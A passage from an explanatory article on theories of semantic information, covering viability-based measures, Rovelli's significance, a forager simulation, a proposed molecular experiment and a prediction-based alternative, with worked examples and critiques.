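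Suppose the agent starts out knowing nothing about the food but sees which side it is on before moving. The agent has no stored information but 1 bit of observed semantic information. This measure also separates observing something from merely being affected by it. A stone warming in the sun acquires information about the light, but that information does not help the stone continue to exist.

### Is low entropy the same as staying alive?

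A mutant of the agent that knows where the food is and always goes to the other side always dies. Its final state is one of the eight dead ones, so its viability is −3 bits. A full scramble raises this to −2.5, because the mutant now finds food by accident half the time. The value of its information is therefore −0.5 bits. But it still has 1 bit of semantic information, because the amount includes every bit that affects viability, for better or worse. This fits awkwardly with defining semantic information by what a system needs to exist, so the value is important as well as the amount.

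A more serious problem appears if every dead agent ends up in the same state. The mutant's final state is then certain, so its viability is 0, the same as that of an agent that always lives. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that low entropy is necessary for staying in a small set of living states but does not guarantee it. They also point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while turning into something else. Real organisms do not decay into a single state, so the problem matters less for them than for simple models.

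One alternative is to define viability as the probability that the system is alive at time τ. This gives the right answer for the mutant, but someone has to specify which states count as alive, and that is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*. Another is to measure how far the system is from thermodynamic equilibrium. This often fails because a system that exchanges energy with both hot and cold surroundings may have no equilibrium state to measure from.

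Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, which is somewhat awkward because they criticise other theories for letting the scientist choose a system's goal. They reply that a viability function must apply to any physical system, whereas a utility function usually suits one situation, and that a system has to exist to achieve almost anything else. They also think it may eventually be possible to derive viability from the dynamics of the system and its environment, which would remove the objection.

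### Rovelli's simpler version

The physicist Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, builds on an early form of the same idea. He begins with correlations that have no meaning. If one end of a compass needle is a north pole, the other must be a south pole, so each end has 1 bit of information about the other. Such correlations are everywhere, and he thinks they have meaning only when they affect an organism's chances of survival.

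He assumes that an organism dies when its entropy rises above some threshold. If P is the probability that this happens by a given time, and P̃ is the probability after we erase a correlation, the *significance* of the correlation is

M = P̃ − P

The correlation is "directly meaningful" if M is not zero. For the agent above, M is 0.5 for the side of the food and 0 for its colour. For the mutant, M is −0.5 for the side, even if every dead agent ends in the same state, as long as that state is above the threshold. Rovelli's version therefore avoids the main fault of negative entropy, but it requires a line between living and dead.

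Whether information has direct meaning depends on circumstances. A bacterium's information about food has direct meaning during a shortage, but not when food is everywhere, because then the bacterium won't starve even without the information. Rovelli therefore also counts a correlation as meaningful if erasing it would make the organism less likely to acquire meaningful information, possibly in another context. He uses this to explain how things like reading a newspaper can be meaningful even though they rarely save anyone's life.

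This broader definition may include too much, because almost any correlation could help an organism learn something useful in some context, and Rovelli does not limit which contexts count. He claims to have explained only the first step towards human meaning, which also requires brains, language and society. In *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, Krzanowski (2020) points out consequences of the model that Rovelli's paper did not make explicit.

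### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) first applied this measure to a fairly realistic organism in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their simulated forager moves at a constant speed and burns fuel. It detects food up to 4 units away, turns towards it, and keeps going in a straight line. It collects any food that comes within 1 unit, and dies when it runs out of fuel.

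The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its heading. At noise level η, the error is equally likely to be any angle up to 180η degrees to either side, so the forager gets log₂(1/η) bits of information each time it detects food. They measured viability as the forager's average lifetime over 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

A forager does not need to aim perfectly, because it collects food it passes close to. It will still reach food 4 units away if its aim is off by less than sin⁻¹(1/4), or about 14.5 degrees. This corresponds to η ≈ 0.08 and about 3.6 bits. The table shows what this geometry implies for food at the edge of the forager's range.

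| Largest possible error | Bits per detection | Chance of collecting the food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8° | 6.6 | 100% |
| 14.5° | 3.6 | 100% |
| 90° | 1 | 16% |
| 180° | 0 | 8% |

The simulations matched this calculation. Losing information made almost no difference to average lifetime down to a threshold of about 3.6 bits, below which lifetime fell steeply. Runs above the threshold averaged about 750 time steps, 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel would last. By the researchers' formula, a forager that starts with half a tank and has a completely random sensor lasts only about 0.8 times as long as a full tank would. An extra bit helped most close to the threshold, while the first bits added to a random sensor helped very little.

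The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two distances, not on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It was also the same for foragers that searched in other ways, such as by wandering at random until they detected something.

Sowinski and colleagues interpret the threshold as the minimum information that the forager needs. But the plateau is not perfectly flat, because a forager that aims slightly wrong has to travel slightly further. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition excludes bits only if scrambling them does not reduce viability at all, so the bits above 3.6 are semantic too. A perfect sensor would then have infinitely many semantic bits, since specifying a direction exactly takes infinitely many. The threshold is much more useful, but to get it we have to decide how large a loss of viability to ignore.

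Sowinski and colleagues also describe viability as "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from the system and not from an outside observer. The forager's lifetime does result from its own movements and the food around it, but the researchers chose to measure lifetime, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy. They found the same threshold when they used the median lifetime or other percentiles instead of the average, so the result at least doesn't depend on which of these statistics they used.

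### A proposed experiment with molecules

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, mention later models with similar thresholds, including one of a planet whose life helps regulate its climate. They also propose a laboratory experiment with molecules that use light to copy themselves, which chemists have already made. Experimenters would put several kinds in a flow reactor, a vessel through which material flows continuously, and vary the light between, say, weak green and strong orange. Each light would favour different molecules. Between periods of growth, the mixture would be inactive and drift back towards equilibrium.

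After a short enough pause, the mixture still contains extra copies of whichever kind did well under the last light, so its makeup carries information about that light. This helps if the next light is likely to be the same. The theory behind the experiment predicts that the gain in production can be proportional to the mutual information between successive environments.

In the simplest version of this theory, two lights are equally common, and only the molecules suited to the present light multiply. Suppose the next light matches the last one 90 per cent of the time, so that the last light carries 0.53 bits of information about the next. A population with the best mixture for these odds would grow, on average, 2^0.53 ≈ 1.4 times as much in each period as the best population without a memory. If the experimenters randomised the order of the lights, this advantage should disappear.

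The experiment would be a good test of whether information helps simple chemical systems grow, but it would not directly test the theory of semantic information, which is about how well a system keeps itself in existence. The memory also belongs to the population, and no single molecule senses the light and responds appropriately. As with the clay crystals that can undergo selection, a tendency to multiply may not be enough to give a system a goal.

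### Stones, storms and crystals

Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a measure that applies to anything, so it should give sensible answers for things that are not alive. A stone is an easy case, because swapping stones between fields would make them no more likely to crumble within a year. None of a stone's information about its surroundings is therefore semantic.

A hurricane is a harder case, because it needs a flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. But if we swapped hurricanes between different parts of the Caribbean in a warm summer, they would be about as strong an hour later. Kolchinsky and Wolpert conclude that the value of information is low for hurricanes too. This gives their measure an advantage over theories that define goals only by self-maintenance, which have trouble explaining why a storm has no goals.

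However, the answer depends on which systems we include. Suppose half the crystals in a collection are ice in a snowfield and the other half are salt in a desert. A crystal's composition carries 1 bit of information about its location. If we reassigned the crystals to places at random, half of the ice would melt in the desert, and the collection's viability would fall. By the definition, the crystals therefore have 1 bit of stored semantic information, although they do nothing with it.

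A defender could say that the information disappears if we consider ice and salt separately. That seems right, but it requires a rule about which systems belong together. Another option is to require *observed* information. The crystals have none, because once we know what a crystal is made of, knowing its surroundings doesn't help us predict what will happen to it. The birds' memories would still qualify if we started measuring in autumn, before they hid their food.

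### The choice of boundary and time span

Where we draw the boundary between system and environment can also change the result. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. If we count the device as part of the environment, the semantic information that keeps the person alive is the environment's information about the person. We could also count the device as part of the person, which makes the same information internal to the system, and neither choice seems wrong.

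The time span matters even more. A bird's memory of its food may make no difference to its survival over an hour but a large difference over a winter. Over 200 years it makes no difference, because the bird will be dead by then either way. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest spans between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

They suggest making these choices more objectively by looking for the boundary, time span and starting conditions that give the most semantic information. This might even detect agents automatically, since they count a system as an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. But the rule could also favour artificial collections like the crystals, so it would probably need some restriction. They leave the details to future work.

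A system has no single amount of semantic information, because the amount depends on these choices, just as a car's fuel consumption depends on its speed. The results aren't arbitrary, though, since people who agree on the choices will calculate the same number.

### Information that matters for something else

The theory is also open to doubts about whether survival is an organism's only goal. For example, if a honeybee detects a mammal near the hive, stings it and dies, the information had negative value for the bee, although it helped the colony. We could measure reproduction instead, or treat the whole colony as the system, but neither helps with someone who studies mathematics for pleasure. Most of what she knows about mathematics has no effect on her survival, so the method would count it as meaningless, although it clearly means something to her.

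Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that almost any goal requires an agent to exist, so information needed for survival usually matters to it. Other information may matter too. Their measure is therefore best understood as identifying one important part of the information that matters.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted in 2017 that anyone could usefully measure semantic information in units. Miłkowski (2020), in *Thinking about Semantic Information*, replies that a system can hold information only in some physical form, which we can measure, for instance by counting its symbols. This is true, but for the agent that knows the side and colour of its food, such a count would give 2 bits without showing which bit matters. Scrambling does show this, so it answers Dennett better, although he could still object to the choices the method requires.

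Miłkowski objects that theories like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's set a low bar for semantic information because they address how a system uses information but not what would make it true or false. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their theory does allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when information has negative value. But the mutant agent is right about where the food is, and dies only because it responds by going the other way.

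Their measure for individual states is more promising. It compares how often a system state and an environment state co-occur to how often they would if they were independent. Suppose all the information in the bacterium's receptor matters to the cell. When the receptor correctly registers that sugar is rising, the measure gives log₂(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.85 bits. When it registers a rise but sugar is falling, the measure gives log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ −2.3 bits, so a negative value means the receptor is misleading the cell.

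This is a reasonable notion of error, but it does not fully determine what a state is about. If food on the left were always red and food on the right always blue, side and colour would be the same bit, and scrambling could not separate them. The same problem arises if flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond.

### Can prediction supply meaning without survival?

Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, offer an alternative that leaves out survival. They consider an agent that only watches its environment and predicts what will happen next. They argue that an observation has meaning for the agent because of how it changes the state of the agent's internal model.

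The model groups together all past sequences that lead to the same predictions, and each group is one state. Suppose the environment produces a stream of 0s and 1s in which a 0 never follows another 0, and after a 1 both digits are equally likely. The agent needs only two states, one for when the last digit was 1 and one for when it was 0. It spends two thirds of its time in the first and one third in the second.

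The meaning of a digit is the state it puts the model into. Crutchfield and Jurgens define its *degree of meaning* as −log₂ of how often the model is in that state. This differs from how surprising the digit is:

| Environment | Observation | Surprise | Degree of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fair coin | heads | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 and 1 alternate | the expected 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0s never adjacent | 0 after a 1 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
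| 0s never adjacent | 1 after a 0 | 0 | 0.58 bits |

A coin toss is surprising but meaningless, because the agent can't use it to predict the next toss. In the third environment, a 0 is always followed by a 1. If the agent saw two 0s in a row, which is impossible under its model, it would be infinitely surprised, but the observation would have no meaning, and the model would return to its starting state. Over time, the average degree of meaning equals the entropy of the model's states, which is about 0.92 bits here.

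The theory has some advantages over scrambling. It gives each observation a meaning without a viability function, and it covers an agent whose model is wrong. If an agent used the model for non-adjacent 0s in an environment that follows another rule, Crutchfield and Jurgens could calculate how far its interpretations would differ from those of an agent with the right model. The theory also allows information to be meaningful when it has nothing to do with staying alive, as mathematics is for the woman who studies it.

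But this kind of meaning does not depend on what the agent wants. Each environment has only one smallest model that predicts as well as possible, so two agents that use it will find the same meaning in every observation, even if one needs what the other avoids. If the colour of food followed a complicated pattern and the side it appeared on followed a simple one, colour would have the higher degree of meaning, even if only the side affected whether the agent starved.

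Crutchfield and Jurgens acknowledge that they cover only half of what an agent does, since real agents also act on what they observe. They intend to relax this restriction in later work. As it stands, the theory would give the same result for a normal bacterium and the mutant that swims away from food if both predicted the sugar equally well.
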